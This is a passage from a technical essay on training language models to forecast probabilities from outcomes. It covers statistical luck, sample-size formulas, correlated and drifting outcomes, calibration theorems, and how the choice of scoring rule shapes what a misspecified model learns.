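The term 2δ(p − y) is luck, and its standard deviation is 2δ√(p(1 − p)). Averaging over n independent questions leaves the gap at δ² but divides the luck by √n. The gap reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance, when

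δ² = 4δ√(p(1 − p)) / √n, which gives n = 16p(1 − p)/δ².

For p = 0.7, the formula gives these numbers:

| Error δ | Expected gap in Brier score | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 336 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1,344 |
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 8,400 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 33,600 |

Halving the error quadruples the number of questions needed to outweigh luck. With fewer questions than that, the less accurate forecaster often scores better by chance. After 100 questions, the forecaster who says 0.8 still has the better total score about 11% of the time, because she leads whenever more than 75 of the events happen.

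The formula applies to an observer comparing two forecasters, but training has much the same limitation because it relies on the same scores to distinguish better forecasts from worse ones. By this standard, AlphaBet's 1,028 outcomes were enough to reveal errors of about 0.06, if the errors affected all questions alike. Errors confined to one kind of question take many more questions to reveal. If a model overstates probabilities by 0.1 only in trade disputes, revealing the error takes 336 trade disputes, which means 16,800 questions if trade disputes make up 2% of the total.

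Training also needs to account for how much a forecast wins or loses by. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, by Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, studies contests in which only the top scorer gets a prize. If everyone believes an event has a 90% chance, a contestant who reports 95% while the others report 90% wins 90% of the time. A contestant who knows and reports the true probability may have no chance of winning if one rival reports 0% and another reports 100%, because one of them will always beat him. A policy gradient avoids this problem by weighing rare large losses against frequent small wins, but it needs enough questions for the rare losses to occur.

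### More forecasts of the same event

Extra rollouts cannot replace extra questions, because all the rollouts for a question share its outcome. In symbols, let r be one rollout's forecast, r̄ the average forecast in its group and q the true probability. With a Brier reward,

advantage = average advantage over many such events + 2(y − q)(r − r̄).

The last term is the luck. In the earlier example with forecasts of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and a true probability of 0.6, the forecast of 0.8 should have had an advantage of 0.02. When the event happened, luck added 2 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24 to that. More rollouts give a more accurate r̄ and a wider choice of reasoning to reinforce, but y − q is the same for all of them. Even with a thousand rollouts, luck would favour every forecast above the average when the event happens and every forecast below it when it doesn't.

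In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) used 16 rollouts per question in some experiments and 32 in others, and saw no clear difference. This is consistent with the algebra, but it is only an informal observation because the experiments with 32 rollouts also gave the model more information.

### Repeated passes over the same questions

Training on a small dataset several times does not help average out luck. Each question has the same outcome on every pass, so y − q keeps the same sign and the luck adds up across passes.

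Repeated passes over the same questions also let the model memorise results, because its weights contain some trace of each one after the first pass. If that trace is enough to recover that the answer to a question was yes, the correct probability given that information is close to 1, and a strictly proper score rewards the model for giving it. The training score keeps improving, but the model also learns to give extreme probabilities, which makes its forecasts of new events worse.

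Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, therefore showed their model each question only once, in chronological order. They report that further passes caused severe overfitting because the model essentially "learns the future". Afifi and colleagues also made a single pass over their roughly 2,100 questions. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, warn that forecasts may approach 0% or 100% after enough passes. They think this probably means the model is no longer searching and reasoning properly, and suggest stopping training early.

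### Training on the true probability

The luck term would disappear if the reward compared each forecast with q instead of y. Nobody knows q for real events, so Levy created an artificial test from school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded one copy of a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for getting close to the answer. For a second copy, Levy treated the answer as a percentage and used it to set a random target. If the answer was 40, the target was 100 with a probability of 40% and 0 otherwise. The best response to that problem is 40 under either reward. Levy rewarded a third copy only for using the right format.

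After 512 problems, the copy trained on the answers was exactly right about 75% of the time. The copy trained on coin tosses averaged about 65% over several runs, no better than the copy that had learned only the format, which scored 67.5%. This failure is unsurprising, because by the sample-size formula it takes about 9,600 outcomes to tell a report of 42% from a true probability of 40%. Counting only exact answers also hides any progress towards roughly correct ones.

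Levy concludes that a model can probably learn from outcomes too, but that it learns orders of magnitude faster from true probabilities. The experiment supports the claim about speed, but it ended too early to show whether luck would eventually average out. Levy later noted that the test used a version of GRPO that divides by the spread of rewards, and that this weakens the results for outcomes.

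### Win probabilities in the NFL

American football offers a way to estimate q for real events because similar situations recur across games. A win probability is a team's chance of winning given the state of play, such as the score, the time left and the position of the ball. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to estimate win probabilities during National Football League (NFL) games and compared it with the betting market.

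The researchers first rewarded each forecast according to who won the game. This failed, they say, because a single result is a noisy target and because the policy gradient corrupted the model's chain of thought.

Football data also contain less information than the number of plays suggests, because all the plays in a game share one final result. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2024), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, discuss a dataset with 229,635 plays from only 4,101 games over 16 seasons. To measure the effect of shared results, they invented a simple version of football in which the ball moves one step left or right at random, reaching either end scores a point, and the game ends after 56 plays. The true win probability in every situation can be calculated exactly. They simulated 4,101 games and fitted a standard machine-learning model to the results. It was only as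 accurate as a model fitted to 56% as many plays with independent results. With half as many games, the figure fell to 31%.

So shared results make football data less informative, but much less so than they do for rollouts. Plays from the same game describe different situations, and a model can learn about each situation from the many games in which it occurs, whereas rollouts for one question all describe the same situation.

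Singh and colleagues remedied this by replacing the result of the game with the win rate from past games in similar states. Suppose a team leads by four points with six minutes left, and teams in that position won 70 of 100 past games. The target is then 0.7, whoever wins this time. A forecast of 0.7 gets the best possible reward, and 0.9 gets a worse one even if the team wins.

The win rate replaces y in the formula for luck. If the true probability is 0.7, a single result typically misses it by 0.46, but a win rate from 100 independent games typically misses it by less than 0.05. Calculating the win rate averages the results before training, instead of leaving training to average them over many updates.

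The win rate is still an estimate. Even in Brill and colleagues' simplified version of football, with 4,101 games to learn from, an interval had to be 6.3 percentage points wide on average to contain the true win probability 90% of the time. Estimates were worst early in the game, when large leads are rare and there are few similar cases. Analysts who count wins also have to choose which situations to treat as similar, since narrow categories contain few games and broad ones mix situations with different probabilities.

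Less obviously, the win rate also limits what the model can learn. If the categories ignore an injury to the quarterback, two plays that differ only in this way have the same target, and the reward penalizes the model for giving them different forecasts. The result of the game is a much noisier target, but over enough games the model would learn from it that the injury matters.

### Calibrated forecasts and corrupted reasoning

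Singh and colleagues also stopped the reward from acting directly on the reasoning. In one version, the model gave its forecast without a chain of thought. In another, it still reasoned first, but the researchers masked the gradient on the reasoning, so that training directly adjusted only how likely the words of the forecast were. The reasoning could still change indirectly, because the same weights produce both.

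With ordinary training, the chain of thought deteriorated until the forecast no longer followed from it, but with the mask the forecast still did.

A plausible explanation is that an ordinary update applies the same advantage, including the part due to luck, to every word in a rollout. If luck pushes the final number too high, later outcomes will tend to bring it back down. But when luck reinforces a confused sentence that doesn't affect the number, nothing corrects it, so such changes can accumulate. Better targets would reduce the effect of luck, but the reward would still depend only on the number, so training still wouldn't reward the model for keeping its reasoning coherent.

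The direct-prediction model matched the betting market's calibration and was better calibrated than a leading general-purpose model that had no training for the task. But both models had the same Brier score as a simple table-based estimator, and the market's score was slightly better. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's advantage to live game information that the others lacked, which is plausible given that three such different methods reached the same score.

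These results are better evidence of calibration than of sensitivity to evidence. A reward based on win rates teaches a model to reproduce a table of those rates, and the trained model did about as well as such a table. A simple correction to the general-purpose model's probabilities might also put it ahead of the trained model. By Murphy's decomposition, a forecaster with worse calibration and an equal Brier score must be better at separating likely wins from unlikely ones, unless the difference in calibration is too small to affect the score.

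The study therefore supports only part of the argument that luck averages out. The reward produced calibrated probabilities once the researchers had removed most of the luck. But to keep the reasoning intact, they had to prevent the reward from affecting it, so its quality did not come from training on outcomes.

### Events with few precedents

The win-rate method needs many past cases, a way of deciding which of them are similar, and rules that stay much the same over time. Political events often lack all three. The United States has held 60 presidential elections, and Lee and colleagues point out that each has its own context, so lessons from one carry over poorly to another. Even if all 60 were comparable, we could use them to estimate a probability near 50% only to within about 13 percentage points either way, at two standard errors.

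For such events, the prediction market price can serve as the target. Lee and colleagues argue that prices are better targets when there are few similar questions and outcomes are better when there are many. Suppose a kind of event has a true probability of 0.7 and the market is consistently wrong by 0.05. The average of N outcomes typically misses by √(0.21/N), so it takes about 84 similar events before that average becomes more accurate than the price. Xu and colleagues describe using prices as trading variance for bias, since prices contain less luck but include bettors' errors. It is also hard to outperform the market with a model trained only on its prices.

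Levy trained small models in this way on 512 Polymarket questions, with a logarithmic reward that compared each forecast with the current price. The smallest model's score improved from −1.66 to −0.42 (higher is better), ahead of the −0.62 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. However, this score measures agreement with the market, and only the small models had been trained for that. When Levy trained models on actual outcomes instead, they ended up answering every question with 50%. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that luck was the obstacle, because the outcome-trained models also had different questions and had to look up their own information in old versions of Wikipedia articles.

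Lee and colleagues also consider using a later price as the target for an earlier forecast. Imagine a question in December about whether a rocket will reach orbit by June, with a crucial test in February that has an even chance of success. The launch has a 90% chance of succeeding if the test goes well and a 30% chance if it doesn't, so the right forecast in December is 60%. If the March price reflects these chances, it will be either 0.9 or 0.3, which also averages 0.6 but varies less than the final outcome of 1 or 0. Training would need about 144 such questions to reveal an error of 0.1 with the March price as the target, compared with 384 with the outcome. Using the March price removes the luck of the launch but not the luck of the test, and it works only if the market is well calibrated in March.

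### Ten thousand outcomes, then a hundred thousand more

A developer training on outcomes alone can also collect many more of them, as Turtel and colleagues did in a 2025 study. They trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, on 10,000 Polymarket questions along with news headlines. In a larger experiment, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from news and other data. Their most accurate version used ReMax, a policy-gradient method that subtracts a baseline from the reward without dividing by the spread of the rewards. They tested it on 1,265 later questions, counting an unreadable answer as a forecast of 50%.

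| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax, 10,000 questions | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| ReMax, 110,000 questions, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training on the first 10,000 outcomes improved the Brier score by 0.016. Training on another 100,000 improved it by at most 0.009, and some of that probably came from combining seven forecasts. The sample-size formula predicts this slowdown, because small errors take far more data to detect than large ones, but the generated questions may also have been less useful than the real ones. Luck also affects the test results. Even with 1,265 questions, the best model's lead of 0.011 over o1 was only just statistically significant, and another trained model's lead of 0.010 was not.

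Training on so many noisy outcomes also damaged the model's writing. Without safeguards, the model switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an answer or wrote broken phrases such as "I s. . ." before giving its forecast. This resembles the corrupted reasoning in the football study, and the same drift could explain it. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for gibberish, stray passages in other languages and missing explanations, which made the problem less common but did not eliminate it. The scoring program could also add a bonus for the quality of the explanation, so the reward in the large experiment was no longer based on outcomes alone. The model's readable reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model learns to reason well from outcomes alone.

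### Most of the gain from one pass

A much smaller experiment shows how quickly the early gains can come. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a guide to the company's Tinker training service, describes training on 1,024 yes/no questions from prediction markets, with 32 forecasts per question and two passes over the data. The model sees a fixed set of background material and cannot search. The guide gives scores on 256 later questions for two open models, shown here as Brier scores:

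| Point in training | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.200 | 0.205 |
| After 256 questions | 0.183 | 0.175 |
| After one full pass | 0.174 | 0.159 |
| Halfway through the second pass | 0.193 | 0.169 |
| After two full passes | 0.171 | 0.153 |

Always stating the training set's base rate would score 0.229, so both models were already using some evidence before training. Nearly nine tenths of the total improvement came in the first pass, and more than half came from the first 256 questions. Only errors of about 0.11 or more can be detected from 256 outcomes, so the models probably began with some large and common faults. Roughly a third of GLM-5.3's early gain came from fixing malformed answers, not from better forecasting. About 1.4% of its answers were malformed at first and earned no reward.

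There are also fewer independent outcomes than training questions. A soccer match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid, for example, becomes three questions, one for each team's victory and one for a draw, and exactly one of them resolves to yes. All the training questions come from at most 613 events.

Both models scored slightly higher after a second pass through the training data, by 0.003 for Qwen and 0.006 for GLM-5.3, so a single repetition is not always harmful. But these gains could be chance. If the forecasts typically moved by 0.1 between two checkpoints (saved versions of the model), luck in the outcomes of the 256 test questions would give the difference in score a standard error of about 0.006.

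The swings during training were larger. Qwen worsened by 0.019 between the end of the first pass and the middle of the second, then recovered. GLM-5.3 improved by 0.035 in the last 16 steps of the first pass after a similar setback. Swings of that size are probably real changes in the models, because each step trains on only 16 questions and a run of unusual outcomes can make the forecasts worse. A developer who keeps the best-scoring checkpoint is picking a winner partly by luck, as in the contests of Witkowski and colleagues, and needs fresh questions to measure how good that checkpoint is.

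## Forecasting a changing world: when more outcomes do not help

The sample-size formula assumes that luck affects each question independently and that outcomes keep occurring at the same rates. An election, war or recession can break both assumptions, because it can decide hundreds of questions at once and may change those rates.

### A thousand questions and one election

Suppose a developer trains a forecaster on 1,000 questions about American policy, with forecast dates just before a presidential election that each party has a 50% chance of winning. If one party wins, the event in each question has a 61% chance of happening; if the other wins, the chance is 39%. The right forecast for every question is therefore 50%.

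Any two of these events have a correlation of only about 0.05, so learning that one happened raises the chance of another from 50% to about 52%. Yet about 61% or about 39% of the 1,000 events will happen, depending on who wins the election, so the share that happens will be about 11 points away from 50%. Adding 10,000 more questions about the same election would not bring that share closer to 50%.

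To see why, let σ² be the variance of each outcome and ρ the correlation between any two. The variance of the average of n outcomes combines n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, which gives

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For independent questions it would be σ²/n. So n correlated questions carry as much information about the average as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For ρ = 0.05:

| Questions | Equivalent number of independent questions |
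|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 |
| 10,000 | 19.96 |

The second column approaches 1/ρ = 20 and never exceeds it.

A forecaster who gambles on the first party would say 61% every time. If the questions were independent, she would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of beating an honest forecaster over 1,000 of them. Here she beats him almost every time her party wins, which is half the time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes this gamble as a way to come top of a benchmark. A forecaster who commits to one election result and makes all her other predictions fit it will either do extremely well or fail completely, which gives her a better chance of first place than calibrated forecasts would.

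Training can produce the same gamble without anyone planning it. Some rollouts will lean towards the eventual winner, and the updates reinforce that lean on all 1,000 questions. Phrasing half the questions the other way round would bring the average outcome to about 50%, but it would not help, because the lean would change direction with the wording and earn the same rewards.

Drawing questions from more independent shocks does help. If the 1,000 questions came from 50 unrelated shocks, with 20 questions each and the same correlation within each group, they would be worth about 513 independent questions. Later forecast dates also help. If the model forecasts after the election, its input can include the result, so the right forecast is 61% or 39% depending on who won, and the remaining luck is independent across questions.

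Developers can remove some of the overlap between questions. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains forecasters on live questions about the next day. Its system generates about 2,000 questions a day, groups those with similar meanings, and keeps 500 spread across subjects. This removes near-duplicates, but a question about oil prices and one about airline shares can look unrelated and still depend on the same war. The confidence intervals for AlphaBet have a similar limitation. Ye and colleagues calculated them by resampling whole events, which treats two events as independent even if they depend on the same election, so the intervals may be too narrow.

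Shared causes also let answers leak from one training question to another. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a model trained on who won an election is then asked who will win the primaries, and it can earn a high reward by using the first answer. Training in date order prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues point out that it still doesn't reproduce the task of forecasting far ahead. The order may not matter much in practice, since Chandak and colleagues tried both date order and random order and found no notable difference.

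### When the rate itself moves

Even independent outcomes can mislead if the process behind them changes. Suppose a kind of event happens 20% of the time for a while and then 40% of the time. A model that trains on equal numbers of outcomes from the two periods, and can't tell the periods apart, learns to forecast 30%. More outcomes in the same proportion would only bring its forecast closer to 30%, which is wrong for both periods.

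The scoring rule is working correctly, because 30% is the best single forecast for the two periods together. But if the new rate persists, that forecast will be off by 0.1, which worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01 on every future question.

The obvious remedy is to forget old outcomes, but short memories let luck back in. Suppose the rate rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.4 over 1,000 questions, and a forecaster always reports the frequency among the last m outcomes. If p is the current rate and d is how much it changes per question, the expected squared error is approximately

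p(1 − p)/m + (dm/2)².

The first term comes from luck and shrinks with a longer memory. The second comes from lag and grows with a longer memory, because the average outcome in memory is m/2 questions old. Here d = 0.0002, and p(1 − p) is about 0.21 in the middle of the rise.

| Outcomes remembered | Typical error from luck | Lag behind the true rate | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.065 | 0.005 | 0.065 |
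| 220 | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.100 | 0.101 |

The best memory is m = (2p(1 − p)/d²)^(1/3), or about 220 outcomes. Remembering all 1,000 is worse than remembering only the last 50.

More outcomes still help if they come from the same stretch of time. With ten times as many questions over the same months, the rate moves a tenth as much per question, and the smallest achievable error falls by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 3.2 in a stable world. But questions from the same months are more likely to be affected by the same shock, so the real gain may be smaller.

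A language model can draw on current news as well as what it learned in training. Suppose it has learned that a central bank usually leaves interest rates alone. That pattern stops holding when inflation returns. If the model has instead learned to expect a rise when inflation is high and officials talk about raising rates, it can use the news to adjust its forecast without new training. So drift does most harm when the relationship between evidence and outcomes changes, or when a model has learned base rates instead of how to use evidence.

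The way developers collect questions can also make the training data differ from the future. Paleka and colleagues describe a company that closes early in 2025. Journalists then write little about it, so a program that generates questions from news is unlikely to produce one about its revenue later that year, even though a forecaster in 2024 could well have faced that question. As a result, sudden endings are too rare in the data. Questions that resolve early can cause the opposite problem. If a dataset from January 2024 contains a resolved question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, the answer must be yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known forecasting dataset had resolved early in this way.

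### A forecaster who is certain of her own calibration

Since the 1980s, statisticians have studied whether forecasts can stay calibrated when outcomes depend on one another and the world changes. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) describes a weather forecaster who is coherent, meaning that she has a single probability distribution over everything that might happen and updates it by the rules of probability. Each day she sees the weather, updates, and gives a probability of rain for the next day.

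His theorem applies to days picked by any rule that doesn't use that day's outcome, such as "days when she said about 30%" or "days after rain". If the rule picks infinitely many days, she must believe with probability one that the frequency of rain on those days will approach her average forecast for them.

The proof starts from the fact that her forecast is her expectation of the outcome, so the expected difference between outcome and forecast is zero given everything she knows. Dividing the difference on the nth selected day by n and adding up the results gives a martingale, a running total whose expected next change is always zero. The variance of the nth term is at most 1/(4n²), so the variance of the total never exceeds π²/24. A martingale with bounded variance converges, and a standard lemma then implies that the average difference goes to zero.

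This proof does not require the days to be independent or the rate of rain to be constant. Luck can therefore average out even in a changing world, if each forecast correctly uses everything that has happened so far.

The 1,000 election questions don't meet this condition, because the forecaster answers all of them before learning any outcome. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making her next forecast always expects to be calibrated. Without that feedback, she expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if she considers them independent. The honest forecaster who says 50% before the election already knows that her record will look miscalibrated by about 11 points.

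The theorem is also limited because the probability of one is the forecaster's own. Dawid gives the example of someone who assumes that rain has a fixed but unknown rate, with all rates equally likely at first. After r rainy days out of n, she forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2). If it rains on 20 of the first 100 days and 40 of the next 100, her next forecast is 61/202, or about 30%. She is coherent and certain that she will be calibrated on every selection of days, yet she understates the chance of rain throughout the second period. Dawid shows that such a forecaster is actually calibrated if the true process is among those her model allows, but her model does not allow a changing rate.

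Evidence of failure cannot reduce her confidence either. Suppose she also forecasts temperatures, and 80% of them turn out above the value she thought they were equally likely to exceed or fall below. If she is coherent, she must still be certain that the miscalibration will not last. Dawid found this conclusion so unreasonable that it weakened his confidence in coherence as a general theory. He asked whether any coherent set of beliefs could be calibrated whatever happened, and thought this "doubtful, although not impossible".

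Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that whatever beliefs a forecaster starts with, there is a possible world in which her forecasts are miscalibrated forever. In that world, the chance of rain depends on her forecast. For example, it rains with probability 80% whenever she says 30%, and with probability 30% whenever she says 70%. Oakes's rule covers every possible forecast, and the chance of rain always differs from the number she stated.

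### Calibration on any sequence, without knowing anything

Oakes's construction sets the weather in response to the forecast, so the forecast must be predictable from the past. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, remove that predictability by letting the forecaster choose her number partly at random. An opponent who controls the weather may know her method and her whole record, but not the number she is about to draw. Foster and Vohra prove that, for any sequence of outcomes, she can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies in the long run.

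Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who controls the weather. The forecaster picks from a finite list of numbers, such as 0%, 10% and 20%, and her loss is her calibration error. If the opponent must announce a strategy in advance, including any randomness in it, the forecaster can work out the true chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest number on her list. Over enough days, the only calibration error left comes from rounding. The minimax theorem of game theory says that in a finite game where one side's loss is the other's gain, a player who may randomise does no worse by announcing her strategy first. So the forecaster must have a single randomised strategy that keeps her error just as small against every opponent, even though it uses no information about any of them.

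The proof shows that such a strategy exists but gives little idea of what it looks like. In one simple version, the forecaster keeps a tally for each number on the list of how far the count of rainy days is above or below what she forecast. Suppose there have been four more rainy days than she forecast on her 30% days, and four fewer on her 40% days. She tosses a coin to choose between 30% and 40% today. Rain would worsen the first tally if she chose 30% and improve the second if she chose 40%, and a dry day would do the reverse. The two effects almost cancel on average, whatever the opponent does. If the tallies differ in size, she uses a biased coin. If some number has a tally of exactly zero, she can use that number. Otherwise a suitable pair of neighbouring numbers always exists, because it can't rain on fewer than 0% of days or more than 100%.

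This result partly supports and partly weakens the argument that luck averages out. Calibration does not require a stable world or independent events, so drift alone need not destroy it. But the forecaster in the proof never looks at the sky. She achieves calibration by tracking her past errors, so it is not evidence that she understands the weather.

A forecaster can also be calibrated over a long record and still be wrong now. In the example where the rate moves from 0.2 to 0.4, a forecaster who always forecasts 0.3 is perfectly calibrated over the two periods together but wrong by 0.1 in each. Foster and Vohra point out that calibration guarantees agreement with past outcomes, which is weaker than a guarantee about future ones. A critic can apply a stricter test by checking calibration separately on odd and even days, or on days after rain. But some randomised methods eventually pass every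 such check that a computer program could carry out, again without any knowledge of the weather.

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) therefore recommends testing expertise with the Brier score. A forecaster can bring the calibration error close to zero on any sequence by keeping good records, but can't do the same for the Brier score, which also depends on telling different days apart.

They also show how to repair a forecaster's calibration without losing what she knows. Their method replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when she gave the same number. If it has rained on 40% of the days when she said 70%, her next 70% becomes 40%. In the long run, and on any sequence, this improves the Brier score by at least her calibration error. The guarantee is limited when rates drift, because it compares the corrected forecasts only with the best fixed table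 of corrections. If a model always says 50% while 1,000 outcomes arrive at a rate of 0.2 and then another 1,000 at 0.4, the corrected forecast at the end is only about 30%.

These guarantees apply only to procedures that keep receiving outcomes, so they don't cover a language model whose weights are fixed after training. A developer can add such a procedure on top of the model. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx and Kuleshov, 2024) does this for general forecasting systems and proves that the calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T forecasts, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. That would keep a model's probabilities calibrated over the long run but, like other statistical corrections, would not improve their resolution.

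Forecasts can also influence the events they describe. Marx and Kuleshov give finance, preventive medicine and predictive policing as examples. Suppose that after a public forecast of 10% for a bank's collapse, depositors stay calm and the chance of collapse is 10%. After a forecast of 98%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 98%. Both forecasts are correct, but their expected Brier scores are 0.09 and about 0.02, where lower is better, so the forecaster is rewarded more for the forecast that ruins the bank. The theorem about proper scores does not apply here, because it assumes that the true probability is the same whatever the forecaster reports. In other cases no published number can be right. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) describes an agent who makes an event happen exactly when the forecast probability is below 50%,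 which keeps the calibration error at 50% or more. A forecaster who randomises can still guarantee calibration if the agent has to decide before seeing the forecast. Training on past events avoids these problems, since nobody can act on a forecast of something that is already over, but they may return once people rely on the trained model.

### What a forecaster's record can prove

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) shows that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass not only calibration tests but any reasonable test that passes or fails forecasters on a finite record of forecasts and outcomes. A reasonable test is one that almost always passes someone who reports the true probabilities, whatever they are. The ignorant forecaster can pass such a test just as reliably, on every possible sequence of outcomes. The proof uses the same kind of game. If the opponent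 had to announce the true probabilities, the forecaster could report them and pass, so some randomised strategy must pass without the announcement.

This result also applies to tests based on a proper score. A Brier score of 0.25 is the best anyone can expect on fair coin tosses but terrible on sunrises, so the examiner would need to know in advance how unpredictable the events are. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but can't establish whether a single forecaster knows the truth.

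GRPO training only requires comparing forecasts of the same event, so Sandroni's theorem does not stop it from favouring better ones. The theorem does limit what we can prove about a finished model's knowledge from its own record.

The ignorant forecaster has to know the test, and passing it may take an enormous amount of computation. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) constructs a test that runs quickly but that she can pass only by solving hard computational problems. In one version, the outcomes spell out a large number in binary, followed by its factors. A forecaster who knows the process can predict the factors, but an ignorant one would have to factor the number, and no one knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that there are tests no ignorant forecaster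 can pass, but they must use conditional predictions, such as what she would forecast in June if May went a certain way. A researcher can at least get these from a language model by giving it invented news and asking again.

### Few measurements of how trained forecasters age

Few studies have measured how well outcome-trained language models forecast as the world changes. Most tests cover only the first few months after the training data end, three for AlphaBet and four for OpenForecaster. Neither study compares forecasts before and after a known change of regime. Chandak and colleagues report OpenForecaster's accuracy by month, but their 302 test questions come to about 75 a month. With so few questions, luck alone would typically move a monthly figure by about five percentage points, so only a steep decline would stand out.

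Han and colleagues come closest to following a forecaster through time, but only for eight days. Each day they trained three small open models on the outcomes of the previous day's questions, using a Brier reward, and saved a copy of each model. They tested all the copies on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from one copy to the next. But later copies had both more training and more recent training data, so we can't tell which helped. All 500 test forecasts also date from a single day, so the same shocks may have affected many of their outcomes. The researchers also discarded live questions that had no available answer by the next evening, about 36% on average, which favours events that publishers report quickly.

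Research on other kinds of models gives reasons to expect some decay. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) compares a model trained once, in January 2012, with one that is updated monthly, and finds that the gap between them widens over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that language models generalise better between nearby years than distant ones, and that the loss is greater when the training text is older than the test text, as it always is for a forecaster in use. But neither result concerns models trained on event outcomes, and a forecaster that reads current news may decay more slowly.

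A direct test would be to freeze a trained forecaster and score it every month for a year or more, alongside its untrained version and a copy that keeps training on new outcomes. All three would need to answer the same questions, because some months are harder to predict than others. If the frozen model's lead over the untrained one shrinks while the updated copy keeps its lead, what the frozen model learned has gone out of date.

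## Five scoring rules, five forecasters: when the model cannot express the truth

If a model cannot produce the right probabilities, training can settle on wrong ones, even in a stable world with unlimited outcomes. The scoring rule can then affect which wrong probabilities the model learns.

### Two groups and one fixed gap

In this example, a model forecasts two equally common groups of questions. Events in the first group happen 5% of the time, and events in the second happen 55% of the time. The model can tell the groups apart, but its design forces it to report a probability exactly 0.2 higher for the second group. It therefore reports r for the first group and r + 0.2 for the second, and training can adjust only r.

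Under the Brier score, the penalty for missing the truth is the average of (r − 0.05)² and (r + 0.2 − 0.55)². It is smallest at r = 0.20, halfway between 0.05 and 0.35, so the best reports are 0.20 and 0.40.

Under the log score, the best r is where the slope of the expected reward is zero:

0.05/r − 0.95/(1 − r) + 0.55/(r + 0.2) − 0.45/(0.8 − r) = 0.

The solution is r ≈ 0.16, so the best reports are about 0.16 and 0.36.

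| Reports | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.55 (the truth) | 0.148 | −0.443 |
| 0.20 and 0.40 (best for Brier) | 0.170 | −0.513 |
| 0.16 and 0.36 (best for log) | 0.172 | −0.510 |

Neither compromise is calibrated. When the Brier-trained model forecasts 20%, the event happens 5% of the time, and when it forecasts 40%, the event happens 55% of the time. Training on more outcomes would only bring the model closer to these wrong numbers. The Brier compromise is right on average, since both its forecasts and the true rates average 30%, while the log compromise's forecasts average only 26%.

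A model that can't tell the groups apart at all has to give every question the same forecast, and the best one is 0.30 under every strictly proper rule. With that forecast, the model is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score (0.21) is worse than that of either compromise.

### How each rule measures distance from the truth

The rules disagree because they put different prices on the same error. The Brier score charges (r − q)² for reporting r when the truth is q, wherever the error occurs. The log score charges

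q log(q/r) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − r)).

Reporting 20% when the truth is 5% and reporting 40% when the truth is 55% are both errors of 15 percentage points, but the penalty on this scale is 0.094 for the first and only 0.046 for the second. So training with the log score brings the forecast closer to the truth in the first group, even though this makes the error in the second group larger.

*Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2015) explains these penalties with a storm forecast. A fisherman stays ashore if the chance of a storm is above 25%, and a restaurant owner calls in fewer staff if it is above 75%. A forecast of 20% when the true probability is 5% misleads only people whose threshold lies between those two numbers. Every proper rule adds up the harm to all such people, giving each threshold c a weight. The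 Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score uses 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about 11 at a threshold of 10% and 4 at 50%. The weights make no difference to a forecaster who reports the true probability, because she misleads nobody.

Elliott and colleagues also simulated the problem with a million observations. In one case, the true log-odds followed a curve, but the model could only fit a straight line. At a point where the true probability was 98%, the fitted model gave 86% under the log score, 82% under the Brier score and 79% under the spherical score, another strictly proper rule. At some decision thresholds, the log and Brier versions would lead to different decisions about 15% of the time. But when the data had a particular symmetry, the rules gave almost the same answer even though the model was wrong.

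### One language model, five rewards

In the August 2026 tariff study, Turtel and colleagues compared five strictly proper scoring rules as rewards for a language model. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, on 7,076 questions and tested it on 965 others, changing only the reward between runs.

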